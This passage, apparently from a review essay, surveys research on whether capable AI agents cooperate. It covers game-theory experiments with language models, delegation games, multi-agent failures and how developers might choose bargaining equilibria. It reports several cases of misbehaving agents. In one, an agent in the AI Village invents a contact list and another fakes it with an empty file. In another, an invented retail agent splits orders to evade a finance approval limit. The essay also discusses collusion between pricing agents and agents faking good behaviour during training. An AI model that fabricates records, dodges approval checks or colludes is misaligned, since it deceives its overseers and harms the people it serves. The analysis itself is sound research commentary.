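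Most of the failures came from the simulator's reversals rather than from a collapse of trust. If all five agents choose stag and the simulator reverses four of those choices, only one stag hunter is left. In 78 per cent of the rounds with four reversed agents, enough agents had originally chosen stag for the hunt to succeed.

When the visible share of stag choices was ten percentage points higher, the next agent was about five points more likely to choose stag. The agents had good reason to tolerate some hare hunting, since in this game an agent should hunt stag if it thinks each of the other four will do so with a probability of about 0.39 or more. Against four partners who choose at random, stag yields 2.75 on average and hare yields 2, even though Liu and colleagues describe everyone hunting hare as the risk-dominant outcome. Requiring all five agents to hunt stag would have tested trust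 better, because the required probability would then rise to about 0.84.

### Cooperation in social dilemmas

The results of Affonso's ten cooperation games differed from those of the coordination games. Most of the cooperation games are prisoner's dilemmas or public goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The table shows some of the models, with the smaller ones in order of release.

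| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, 2.5 Flash 28.5%, 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Opus 4.5 70.4%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |

If capability determined cooperation, the three developers' models should move in the same direction. Instead, OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation and Google's cooperated more. Google's trend did not last, as Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than its predecessor. Affonso finds that the developer predicts a model's cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability, and suspects differences in how companies train their models after the initial stage of learning from text. (The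 paper's warning that GPT-5 Mini defects 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini is a slip. By its own figures, defection rose from about 50 to 94 per cent.)

Anthropic's larger models stand out for how often they cooperate, but they may have had easier partners. They played only against fixed programs, once in each game, while Haiku 4.5 also played against 15 other models, some of which hardly ever cooperated. In the games where Affonso measured responses, Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in 72 per cent of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in 50 per cent. Opus caused some of that difference itself, because programs that copy their partner cooperate more when the partner does, so we can't tell from these figures how much more cooperative Opus really is.

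A cleaner comparison comes from three pairs of models in which only one reasons at length before answering. The extra reasoning improved the models' scores in games of strategic depth. It barely changed cooperation for Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.3 per cent with reasoning and 39.8 without) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (26.5 and 28.5). DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model, cooperated somewhat more than DeepSeek V3 (36.6 per cent and 31.0). Better strategic reasoning evidently does not make models much more cooperative, and in these pairs it did not make them much more selfish either.

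*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with public goods games by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) and Yadav and colleagues (2026), which found that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation and that capable models can fail to cooperate even when they would lose nothing by it. The second finding is the more troubling for the optimistic view that advanced agents will cooperate, since an agent has no selfish reason to withhold help when it loses nothing by giving it.

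Reasoning could do harm because an agent can work out that nobody can punish a defection in the last round of a repeated game. In games that all the players knew would last ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of ninth rounds and in no tenth rounds. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of tenth rounds.

In the standard version, players get 3 each when both cooperate and 1 each when both defect. Over ten rounds, two agents that always cooperate earn 30 each, and two that defect only in the last round earn 28 each. But if both expect defection in the tenth round, neither loses anything by defecting in the ninth, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Two agents that followed the argument to the end would defect in every round and earn 10 each. Gemini 3 Pro took only the first step. A model that reasoned further and expected its partner to do the same would earn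 far less, even though its reasoning would be correct in this game.

### One benchmark, several kinds of game

GT-HarmBench, a benchmark built on the MIT AI Risk Repository, puts models in stories about dangers such as an arms race in autonomous weapons. Each of its 2,009 scenarios is one of six types of game between two players who each have two actions. When fifteen models played against copies of themselves, the pairs reached the highest joint payoff 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. That average covers very different problems, including games in which the players have no conflict.

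The results by type of game are more useful. Pairs reached the joint maximum in about 80 per cent of the games of Chicken but in only 44 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. The 44 per cent is not comparable with the 40 to 60 per cent often given for people, because the human figure counts individuals who cooperate, whereas the models' figure counts games in which both players do. If the copies chose independently, each would have to cooperate about two-thirds of the time for both to cooperate in 44 per cent of games. More capable models did not always do better.

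Models also reached a Nash equilibrium about 6 per cent more often, and the joint maximum about 4 per cent less often, when the scenarios stated the payoffs as numbers. Telling them about a contract with penalties, a trusted mediator or side payments raised the share of joint maxima by 14 to 18 percentage points. These arrangements were only described in the instructions, so the result doesn't show that models would negotiate an agreement themselves or keep one when breaking it would benefit them.

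### Shared resources

In a shared-resource game, today's choices affect how much is left tomorrow. Piatti and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, an early test in which groups of language models live off a renewable resource. Most groups failed to preserve the resource, but groups used it more sustainably when agents considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The models tested are now old, but the design has influenced later work.

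Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran a newer version with four households that share a reserve of electricity. Each household has spare energy by day and needs energy at night. It can save energy in its own battery, give some to the reserve, use less, or draw on the reserve. The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own electricity running and did not mention preserving the reserve. The agents could not talk or see what the others took.

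The reserve regrows fastest when it is half full, as a fish population might. Suppose it holds at most 100 units and regrows 10 per round at half capacity. Starting from 50, four agents that take 2.5 units each per round can continue forever. If each takes 3, the reserve shrinks slowly at first and then faster, and in the 14th round it can no longer supply them. All four would have been better off in the long run if each had taken a sixth less.

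The experiment used groups of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. All three models preserved the reserve when the households' needs were no greater than its maximum regrowth per round, but drained it when needs were 10 or 20 per cent above that maximum. At 20 per cent, they requested between 1.04 and 1.48 times the maximum regrowth over the first 12 rounds, and the reserve fell below its most productive level between the fifth and seventh rounds. The agents then had to rely more on back-up energy, and the low charge damaged the reserve's capacity.

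Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued the next round's electricity 95 per cent as much as the current round's. So although the models' behaviour resembles a tragedy of the commons, in which self-interest ruins a shared resource, restraint was in each agent's own interest, provided that it cared about the future and expected similar restraint from the others. The models behaved like households that cared much less about later rounds.

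That makes this failure unusual, because better foresight should prevent it. The experiment doesn't show whether it does, since it did not compare weaker and stronger versions of the same model, and two of the three models were small and cheap. The instructions may also have encouraged the agents to put tonight's electricity first. People who manage real commons successfully usually watch each other and punish overuse, which these agents could not do.

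### Can toy games tell us about advanced agents?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that experiments like these cannot provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Simple games leave out too much, and in complicated ones it is hard to tell whether an agent was uncooperative or just confused. Models have read about the classic games during training. Their choices also change with the wording of a scenario, even when the payoffs stay the same. A model that realises it is being tested may also behave differently from one that doesn't.

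The studies above support several of these complaints. Adding numbers changed behaviour in GT-HarmBench. Affonso replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with arbitrary letters, but kept payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which any model trained on game theory textbooks could recognise. Half of Fable 5's answers to Malenfant's game were malformed, which shows how hard it is to distinguish unwillingness from confusion.

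Newer models have made another of the foundation's objections partly out of date. Drawing on work from 2024, the foundation says that language-model agents are not very strategic, so their apparent cooperation may be mere incompetence and give false reassurance. That was a fair description of many earlier models. But when Malenfant varied the stakes, Sol changed its behaviour at a share of the reward within about 0.013 of the point where a perfectly self-interested agent would have. An agent that follows its incentives so closely is choosing strategically, at least in a simple game.

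The foundation proposes studying the properties of individual agents instead of judging whole scenarios. These properties include motives such as altruism and spite, the ability to model others, communication and commitment, attitudes to norms, and strategic skill. For each property, researchers would study how it affects the outcome when agents interact and how strongly a given agent has it. They would also separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do, since an agent that can deceive may rarely do so.

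For a stag hunt, researchers could measure how likely an agent thinks a stranger is to hunt stag, and how much weight the agent gives to its partner's payoff. As with the prosocial learners in the previous section, an agent that gives this payoff more weight needs less confidence in its partner to hunt stag itself, so the two measurements together would predict its choice. Measuring both in many settings would make the result less likely to depend on the wording of a single game.

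This proposal is sensible, but the original problems remain. Measuring altruism or trust still means putting a model in a situation and watching what it does, and the model may recognise that situation as a test too, though the foundation thinks such tasks are sometimes easier to disguise. The foundation also admits that its list may omit or misdescribe an important property, which could make earlier analysis obsolete.

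Properties can also combine in ways that nobody predicts. All of Fable 5's teams failed, even though its willingness to help a reliable partner would have suggested that they would do well. Whether the cause was distrust or bad formatting, the problem appeared only when the agents played the whole game. The foundation accepts that simulations can help check predictions based on agents' properties.

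Defenders of the games argue more persuasively that a good experiment changes one payoff and checks whether behaviour changes where the theory predicts, rather than relying on a single cooperation rate. A model could have memorised the usual answer to the prisoner's dilemma, but memory alone is unlikely to produce a switching point that moves correctly with the cost of investigating in a game it has never seen. Such tests can also refute a general claim without closely resembling the real world. If capable agents often fail in a simple game where they understand the payoffs and share an interest in success, the claim that capable agents always cooperate is hard to maintain.

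The sensitivity to wording is also a hazard for whoever deploys a model that chooses stag under one description and hare under another. Businesses will write instructions for their agents, and few will know which phrases make the agents more cooperative. The games can reveal this hazard, but they can't show how often it will arise in practice.

### What would show that capability helps?

A convincing test would vary capability while keeping almost everything else the same. Models from different companies also differ in training, so researchers could instead give one model different amounts of time to reason, as in Affonso's three pairs, or test successive versions from the same training run. The instructions should state each agent's own payoff and not ask it to help the group.

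In a stag hunt, Affonso's coordination score would rise whether mismatches gave way to joint stag hunting or to joint hare hunting, so researchers should count all three outcomes separately. The optimistic view predicts that joint stag hunting becomes more common as models improve, even when hunting stag is worthwhile only if an agent is at least 90% confident that its partner will do the same. If mismatches disappear but the agents increasingly hunt hare together, greater capability has made them better at predicting each other but not at choosing the better equilibrium.

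A one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of the optimistic view, because cooperation there mainly reflects what an agent values. A better test would let agents make binding conditional commitments and check whether more capable agents use them to reach mutual cooperation. If they understood the option and still defected, the theorems about conditional commitments would give little reason to expect cooperation in practice.

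Researchers need roughly 400 independent games with each model to reliably tell a 50 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one, and Malenfant's main comparison had 45. Rounds within one game don't count as independent, since each round depends on those before it.

The electricity reserve may be the most revealing test. Patient self-interest is enough to preserve it, so an agent's incentives don't force it to defect. If stronger versions of the same models preserved the reserve under the same instructions, that would be good evidence that capability can remove at least the failures caused by short-sightedness. If they drained it despite understanding how it regrows and having every reason to care about later rounds, that would be strong evidence against the optimistic view.

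## Is it enough to align each agent with its own principal?

Hammond and colleagues observe that most AI safety research concerns a single system. Much of it aims at intent alignment, which means getting the system to try to do what its principal wants. Even if this succeeded for every agent, the agents could in theory still produce outcomes that all their principals dislike. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two agents that represent their principals perfectly both defect, and each principal gets 2 when both could have had 4. Researchers disagree about how much of this problem would remain in practice and whether it needs separate work.

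### The case for alignment

An aligned agent can ask its principal before it does anything drastic. For example, before it carries out a threat that would hurt both sides, it can tell its principal, and the two principals can talk. It also doesn't seek more conflict than its principal wants, whereas a misaligned agent may have learned in training to value beating its rivals.

Principals can also remove the interaction between agents. As described earlier, Rohin Shah argued that principals who could coordinate fully might as well share one agent. Alternatively, a single organisation may run all the agents, set their goals and change any that conflict. Principals who keep separate agents can at least replace one that repeatedly gets them into conflicts.

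These remedies suit some settings better than others. Before principals merge their agents, they have to agree on what the merged agent should aim for, so they must again decide how to divide the gains. Deciding this themselves is still safer than leaving it to two agents that have already made incompatible commitments. But two rival shops that handed their pricing to one agent would in effect form a cartel. As for replacing bad agents, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition favours cooperative agents only if partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can react before the damage builds up. An agent's reputation may not follow it if its developer retrains it or hides who is behind it.

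### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates what alignment covers from what it leaves out. It studies games in which each principal hands all its decisions to one agent. Each combination of the agents' actions has one set of payoffs for the agents, reflecting what they pursue, and another for the principals. The principals can lose because an agent fails to serve its own principal or because the agents fail to work together. Either failure can come from preferences or ability, so the paper defines four measures, each between 0 and 1.

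- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten would not change its preferences, so the measure first puts both sets of payoffs on a standard scale.
- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best reply, given what the others do. An agent that could have got anything from 0 to 10 and gets 8 scores 0.8.
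- Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences match those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the whole group's welfare. It is 1 only if all the agents want exactly the same thing.
- Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best available result the agents manage to close. If each agent makes its best reply, the worst equilibrium averages 3 and the best result averages 4, a group that can be relied on for 3.5 scores 0.5.

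In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for taking the Autobahn alone and 3 if the other car takes it too. It gets 2 for taking the beachfront road alone and 0 if the other car takes it too. The passengers have their own preferences, and the first car's passenger would rather take the beachfront road to see the sea.

| First car's road | Second car's road | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
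|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it. The passengers get 2 and 3, although they could have had 4 and 6. Both cars have an individual capability of 1, because each makes its best reply. On the scale used in Sourbut and colleagues' experiments, the first car's alignment with its passenger is about 0.24 and the second's is about 0.90, so the first car's misalignment is the main problem.

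Better cooperation between these cars would help, but perhaps only a little. If they maximised their own total, they would take different roads, but that total would be the same whichever car took which road. If the first car got the Autobahn, the passengers would receive 3 each, only 1 more for the first passenger and no more for the second.

Alignment does much more. If each car adopted its passenger's payoffs, one equilibrium would be for the first car to take the beachfront and the second the Autobahn, which is the best outcome for both passengers. The reverse would also be an equilibrium, since neither car could gain by switching alone. The passengers would then get 3 each instead of 4 and 6. But the cars would stay in this worse equilibrium only if each were completely certain of what the other would do. With the slightest doubt, each would do better to switch to the road its passenger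 prefers.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that in other games, perfectly aligned agents that always make their best reply can have a single equilibrium, in which the principals lose almost as much as they possibly could. An example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 99, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 100 while the other player gets 0. Both agents defect, so each principal gets 1 instead of 99, a loss of 98 on a scale from 0 to 100.

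Agents that are each aligned with their own principal can fail together even when the principals want nearly the same thing. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that number. If they differ, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, and both would be happy with 100 each. But a player who expects the other to name 100 does better to name 99, a player who expects 99 does better to name 98, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

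The main theorem in the paper puts a ceiling on the principals' loss, which is the gap between the best average payoff available to them and the one the agents deliver. In simplified form:

principals' loss ≤ misalignment + mistakes + missed cooperation + remainder

Misalignment grows as the agents' preferences move away from their own principals'. Mistakes measure the welfare that agents may lose when they don't play their best responses. Missed cooperation measures how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents fail to close. The remainder arises when the agents want different things and their relative weighting of the principals differs from the one implied by the principals' own payoffs.

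The earlier concert game shows why those weights matter. Bach gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 1, while Stravinsky gives each player 2, so Bach has the higher total. If player 2's agent expresses the same preferences in numbers four times as large, the totals become 8 for Bach and 10 for Stravinsky. Agents that maximise the total then switch to Stravinsky, although each is still perfectly aligned with its principal. Perfect alignment and perfect capability therefore guarantee a Pareto-efficient outcome, but not the one with the highest total for the principals.

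Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each. The principals did better on average as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability. They attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games.

They conclude that good outcomes generally require success on all four measures. Guaranteeing a good outcome does require all four, but a particular game may need less, as the route example shows. More alignment can even make outcomes worse, because the theorem only sets an upper limit on the loss and doesn't predict its actual size. In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, perfectly loyal agents earn their principals 2 each. Agents that counted 70 per cent of each other's payoff as their own would both cooperate and earn their principals 4 each.

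### Conflicts that the principals would reject

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni consider when aligned agents might still start a conflict that their principals would not endorse. They count a conflict as endorsed only if the principal would have accepted it, on reflection, when deploying the agent. By this definition, a war is still unendorsed if the principal approves it later because bad advice has warped its judgement.

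In their analysis, cooperation fails only if the agent either lacks an ability it needs to cooperate or misunderstands what its principal wants, and consultation then does not catch the problem. The misjudged threat described earlier is a failure of ability, because the threatener could not find out how seriously its target took the threat.

Misunderstanding can do just as much harm. Suppose an agent can accept a settlement worth 40 to its principal or hold out for 60, with a 20 per cent chance that holding out leads to a conflict. If the agent thinks its principal would lose 20 in a conflict, holding out has an expected value of 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 20, or 44, so it holds out. If the principal would actually lose 100, the expected value is only 28 and the agent should have settled. An agent can also misjudge how its principal would want it to approach a hard bargaining problem, for example how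 long to think before committing.

Asking the principal would correct such errors if the agent asked in time and got a good answer. But in a commitment race, an agent that stops to ask may lose to one that does not, so even a loyal agent has a reason not to ask. It may also see no need to ask, since a promise to punish bullies looks harmless until the agent meets another with a different idea of bullying. And a principal who depends on AI advice may give a bad answer because of that advice. Clifton and colleagues want research on how to stop agents from making early commitments they cannot undo and how to keep AI-assisted deliberation from being corrupted.

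An optimist could argue for leaving that research to the aligned agents, which might do it much faster than people. Clifton and colleagues accept much of this argument and would postpone questions that future assistants can answer. They give priority to working out how to use such assistants safely. That priority seems right, since an assistant cannot help prevent a commitment that it or another agent has already made.

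They also argue that alignment may not be necessary for reducing conflict. If developers select agents for outscoring their rivals, the agents may learn to harm those rivals, whatever else they come to want. Developers can remove this pressure by not rewarding relative success, even if they cannot predict the agents' other goals. The argument applies only early in training, before an agent starts to behave well just to get through training with a bad goal intact.

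### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The effect of alignment depends on the kind of failure. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goal. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as between competing sellers. When people do want cooperation, the failure is miscoordination if the agents share a goal and conflict if their goals only partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive game that is not Pareto-efficient, which includes an exhausted fishery as well as a war.

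Agents aligned with rival principals will have conflicting goals, so we can't expect alignment to end conflict. Alignment may make collusion worse, because a pricing agent that keeps prices high is doing what the seller wants. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents grow more capable, but warn that conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' incentives, may get worse.

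The driving experiment described in the opening section shows that agents can fail to coordinate even when they all have the same goal. A vision model described each road scene to both drivers, which then chose their actions. Because the drivers had learned opposite national rules for emergency vehicles, they usually failed to clear a path.

Each driver did roughly what a principal in its own country would have wanted. Testing either driver alone, or two drivers trained on the same rule, would probably have revealed no problem. Aligning each driver better with its own principal would not have helped, because the drivers lacked a shared convention.

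### Failures inside one organisation

A single organisation could have trained both drivers on the same rule. It can also prevent rival principals from setting its agents against each other. But Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They identify six kinds of failure that can arise even when one organisation controls every agent:

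- one agent's error spreads through the others;
- agents misunderstand each other's messages;
- agents built on similar models share the same blind spots;
- agents agree with each other instead of checking;
- agents misjudge what the others know or intend;
- agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense.

In an invented example of the last of these, a retailer has one agent that tries to keep every product in stock and another that tries to limit the cash tied up in stock. The stock agent orders three months' supply, and the cash agent responds by delaying orders. The stock agent then marks everything as critical. When the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts, runs short of some products and has too much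 of others.

Here the agents faithfully pursue goals that their common principal chose badly. This Goodhart effect is easier to fix than it would be between two separate companies, because the retailer controls both agents and could judge them by total profit.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from the AI Village, a public experiment where agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents from different developers were organising an event there. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for the list over four days, wasting more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

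The agents trusted a shared record that one of them had corrupted. They had no conflict of interest, and nothing suggests that they wanted to waste their time. The models are now old, so newer ones might notice an empty file sooner. But having a second agent check the first may help less than an organisation expects. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. In those cases, comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

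Many of these failures have ordinary remedies. For example, an agent that books travel could require a completed form instead of a free-text message, so that it stops and asks if the departure airport is missing. Common control may therefore still be useful, but the evidence from inside organisations shows that somebody has to design how the agents work together, even if each is loyal and they all answer to the same principal.

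### Performance depends on the other agents

Even a well-run group of agents has to deal with people and agents outside the organisation. Trivedi and colleagues argue that when others adapt to an agent, its performance depends on the equilibrium they reach together, not only on its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions). Developers usually train and test an agent in an environment where the chance that an action produces a given result stays fixed. After deployment, customers, competitors and regulators respond to the agent, so those chances can change.

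A developer who tested one of the two cars on empty roads would find that it scored 6 on the Autobahn and 2 on the beachfront, and would conclude that it should always take the Autobahn. Two cars with that policy get only 3 each, even though each drives as well as it did in the test. Taking turns on the Autobahn would give them an average of 4 each.

Trivedi and colleagues expect the problem to grow with capability. The more an agent gains from a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason those people have to behave differently. A powerful agent may also tip a market or an institution from one equilibrium into another, and habits and infrastructure can make the change hard to reverse.

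Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a capable agent could avoid this by predicting how everyone will adapt, for three reasons. There are no past data about a world that contains the new agent, others may change their behaviour because they know it is predicting them, and there are too many participants to model fully.

These difficulties are real, but they do not rule out good predictions. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's prediction remains correct when they all act on their predictions, so it is possible to predict people who react to being predicted. Prediction is harder when a game has several equilibria, because an agent that can describe them all may still not know which one the others expect. The argument therefore supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. A highly capable agent trained on its own might cooperate well, but its developer could not establish this by testing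 it in isolation.

### What single-agent tests leave out

A developer can learn a good deal about an agent's alignment by testing it alone and comparing its preferences with its principal's. Capability is harder to measure, because an observer has to know what the agents could have achieved as well as what they did achieve. To separate individual from collective capability, the observer also needs to see the agents acting both alone and together. In their simulations, Sourbut and colleagues estimated alignment from limited observations much more accurately than either individual or collective capability.

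Adding more tasks to a test does not solve this. Trivedi and colleagues call a test static if its situations do not depend on the agent's policy, and dynamic if the other participants change their strategies in response to the agent. Many safety tests that include other participants script their behavior. Affonso's test of the most capable language models, described in the previous section, had the same weakness because the models played against fixed programs.

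A dynamic test is harder to design because researchers must decide how quickly the other participants adapt, how far they reason about the agent's own reasoning, and which kind of equilibrium is the target. The results must also be comparable across runs and groups of participants. Trivedi and colleagues know of no method that meets all these requirements. Andon Labs' vending-machine competition comes closer than a scripted test because the models respond to each other, but its published results are from few runs.

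Nobody can test every combination of agents either. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, even without duplicates. In Manheim's threshold model, any four agents worked well together but adding a fifth caused the collapse, so testing all the pairs would have missed the danger. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually exposing the system to real consequences. Experience from actual use is still limited. The companies they consulted rarely designed their agents to coordinate with one another, and most outward-facing agents had narrow tasks.

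For now, a developer could report which other agents it tested a model with, whether those agents could adapt, and how the principals fared. A high score for following instructions would not provide this information.

### Measuring the loss that remains

Because theory shows that aligning each agent with its principal doesn't guarantee the best joint outcome, the most useful experiment would measure how much principals lose even when their agents are well aligned. Researchers could have pairs of people play games with known payoffs for real money through AI agents, after first checking how accurately each agent represents its principal. They could then pair agents from different developers and compare the principals' combined earnings with the maximum possible.

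The games should include some where loyal agents have a good equilibrium and others, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where they do not. If principals with well-aligned agents came close to the joint maximum in the first group but not the second, developers would know to concentrate on changing incentives. Large losses in both groups would mean that the agents also needed help choosing an equilibrium.

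The researchers could test the value of consultation by letting agents pause to ask their principals and varying how much the agents lose by waiting. The optimistic case would be much stronger if agents asked before making irreversible commitments even when a rival might commit first. It would be weaker if they asked only when they lost nothing by waiting, or if the principals' answers did not prevent the clash.

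The same agents could also play under a single organisation, with either separate targets or one shared target. If the shared target removed most of the losses, bad targets probably caused them. If losses persisted, the organisation would have to look at how its agents communicate and what they assume about each other.

In games between sellers, researchers should also record what the buyers pay. Two agents that each serve their own seller perfectly could maximize the sellers' joint profit and leave the buyers worse off than less loyal agents would.

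## Can developers choose the equilibrium before deployment?

Loyal agents can still clash if they try to play different equilibria. Their developers could agree on an equilibrium before deployment, or leave the choice to the agents, which may by then negotiate better than any person. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Torges argues that alignment alone does not address the risk of a catastrophic bargaining failure, and that developers cannot safely delegate the problem to their systems. He thinks developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted agents they will build, though he doesn't consider their success guaranteed.

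### Who is better placed to coordinate?

One possible reason less capable negotiators do better is that they don't yet know who will have the upper hand. Suppose two companies expect their systems to compete for a surplus of 100, and nobody knows which system will be stronger. Without an agreement, the stronger system will get 70, the weaker will get 10, and the conflict will destroy the remaining 20. Each company expects 40 on average, so both would agree to split the surplus equally and get 50 each. Once they know which system is stronger, its owner will refuse, because 70 is more than 50. Both could still gain from a split of 75 to 25, but they would have to bargain over it, and the bargaining may fail.

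Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the general point that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future, so the parties have to make them early. This conflicts with the common advice to delay lasting agreements until people know more.

Agents that can bind themselves may also have a reason not to learn about each other. An agent that checks the other's demand before choosing its own is probably willing to adapt, so the other gains by demanding more from any agent that checks. Knowing this, the first agent may prefer to commit without checking and risk a clash. Greater intelligence does not remove this incentive. Developers are less exposed to it because they can talk for months before deployment, and because people find it hard to bind themselves irrevocably. They can also proceed in small steps, as in a form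 of disarmament described by Conitzer and Oesterheld. Players take turns giving up options, and each confirms the other's last step before taking its own.

The opposing view is that capable agents will understand the danger as well as Torges does and have better tools for avoiding it. Agents can read each other's code, make conditional commitments and respond to situations that no developer foresaw, whereas an agreement between companies will cover only a small share of what their agents meet. Even DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), expects advanced AI systems to adopt by default the method he considers most promising. He still wants people to act, because the agents or their developers might mistakenly rule out the method before anyone uses it.

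The case for advance coordination is strongest when the conflict would also harm outsiders, as a war would, but between rival shops such coordination would amount to a cartel.

### A shared welfare function

The most demanding proposal is for the principals to agree on a welfare function and let each agent punish any other that departs from it. The threat of punishment is necessary because the principals still want different things. Similarly, people who start a business together agree on its aims, penalise partners who work against them, and renegotiate from time to time.

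Choosing the welfare function is itself a bargaining problem. Three reasonable welfare functions each select a different one of the four patterns of play in the earlier table for the asymmetric game of Chicken.

- The highest total payoff comes from having player 2 swerve every time, which gives the players 5 and −1.
- Taking turns gives the highest product of the players' gains over what each could secure alone.
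- Having player 1 swerve in 12 rounds out of 19 gives them equal payoffs.

Player 2's principal would hardly accept the highest total, since player 2 can guarantee itself −1 without any agreement.

Principals who agree on the function must also agree on the exact pattern of play, on what counts as a departure from it, and on how long a punishment should last. For example, if they choose taking turns but don't settle who swerves first, both agents may drive on in the first round and crash. If the principals agree on all this, their agents have little left to clash over in the situations the agreement covers.

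### An agreed way of forming beliefs

Principals who disagree about fairness might still agree on how their agents should interpret evidence. Such an agreement would help with the prior selection problem, in which a threatener and its target hold different beliefs about whether the threat is real. In the earlier example, the target gave in only if it thought the probability that the threat was real was above 0.1.

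Suppose the developers agree that both agents will estimate this probability from a shared record of past threats. Each agent takes the number of refused threats that threateners carried out, adds 1, and divides by the total number of refusals plus 2. If the record shows 18 refusals and no threats carried out, both agents estimate 1/20, or 0.05, so the threatener expects a refusal and makes no threat. If threateners carried out 4 of the 18, both agents estimate 0.25 and the target pays, so again nobody carries out a threat.

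But equally reasonable rules favour different sides. A rule that adds 3 instead of 1, and 6 instead of 2, also starts from even odds but gives the record less weight. After 18 refusals with no threat carried out, it gives a probability of 3/24, or 0.125, so the target pays. Developers who expect their agents to make threats would prefer this rule, while those who expect their agents to receive them would prefer the original. The choice should be easier for developers who don't yet know which position their agents will be in.

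Developers may find it harder to install the rule than to agree on it. A neural network's expectations about other agents may be spread throughout the network, leaving no single number for one developer to set and another to check.

### Agents that accept several standards

Developers could instead build flexible agents like those Stastny and colleagues tested, which follow "norm-adaptive policies". Developers would not have to choose a single standard of fairness, as long as the standards their agents accept overlap and the agents have some way of choosing one they share.

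Developers would have to keep their agents flexible, however, and a stubborn agent still does better against a flexible one. In the concert game, a coin toss between two flexible agents gives the principals 3 and 1.5 on average. If only one principal switched to a stubborn agent, that principal would get 4 as player 1 or 2 as player 2. Developers would therefore need to inspect each other's agents, or test them together, before relying on a promise of flexibility.

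### Keeping the demands and softening the conflict

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. It requires no agreement about fairness. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for principals who send delegates to play a game and cannot assign probabilities to how the delegates will play. These principals can't tell whether a tougher delegate would do better than a gentler one, but they can recognise a change that helps in every case. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* describes a version in which the agents make commitments that leave the game strategically equivalent to the original but with better payoffs.

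The usual approach is to make conflict less destructive while the agents keep bargaining as if it were as destructive as before. DiGiovanni gives single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent, though he warns that the analogy is imperfect. The simulated war described earlier works the same way.

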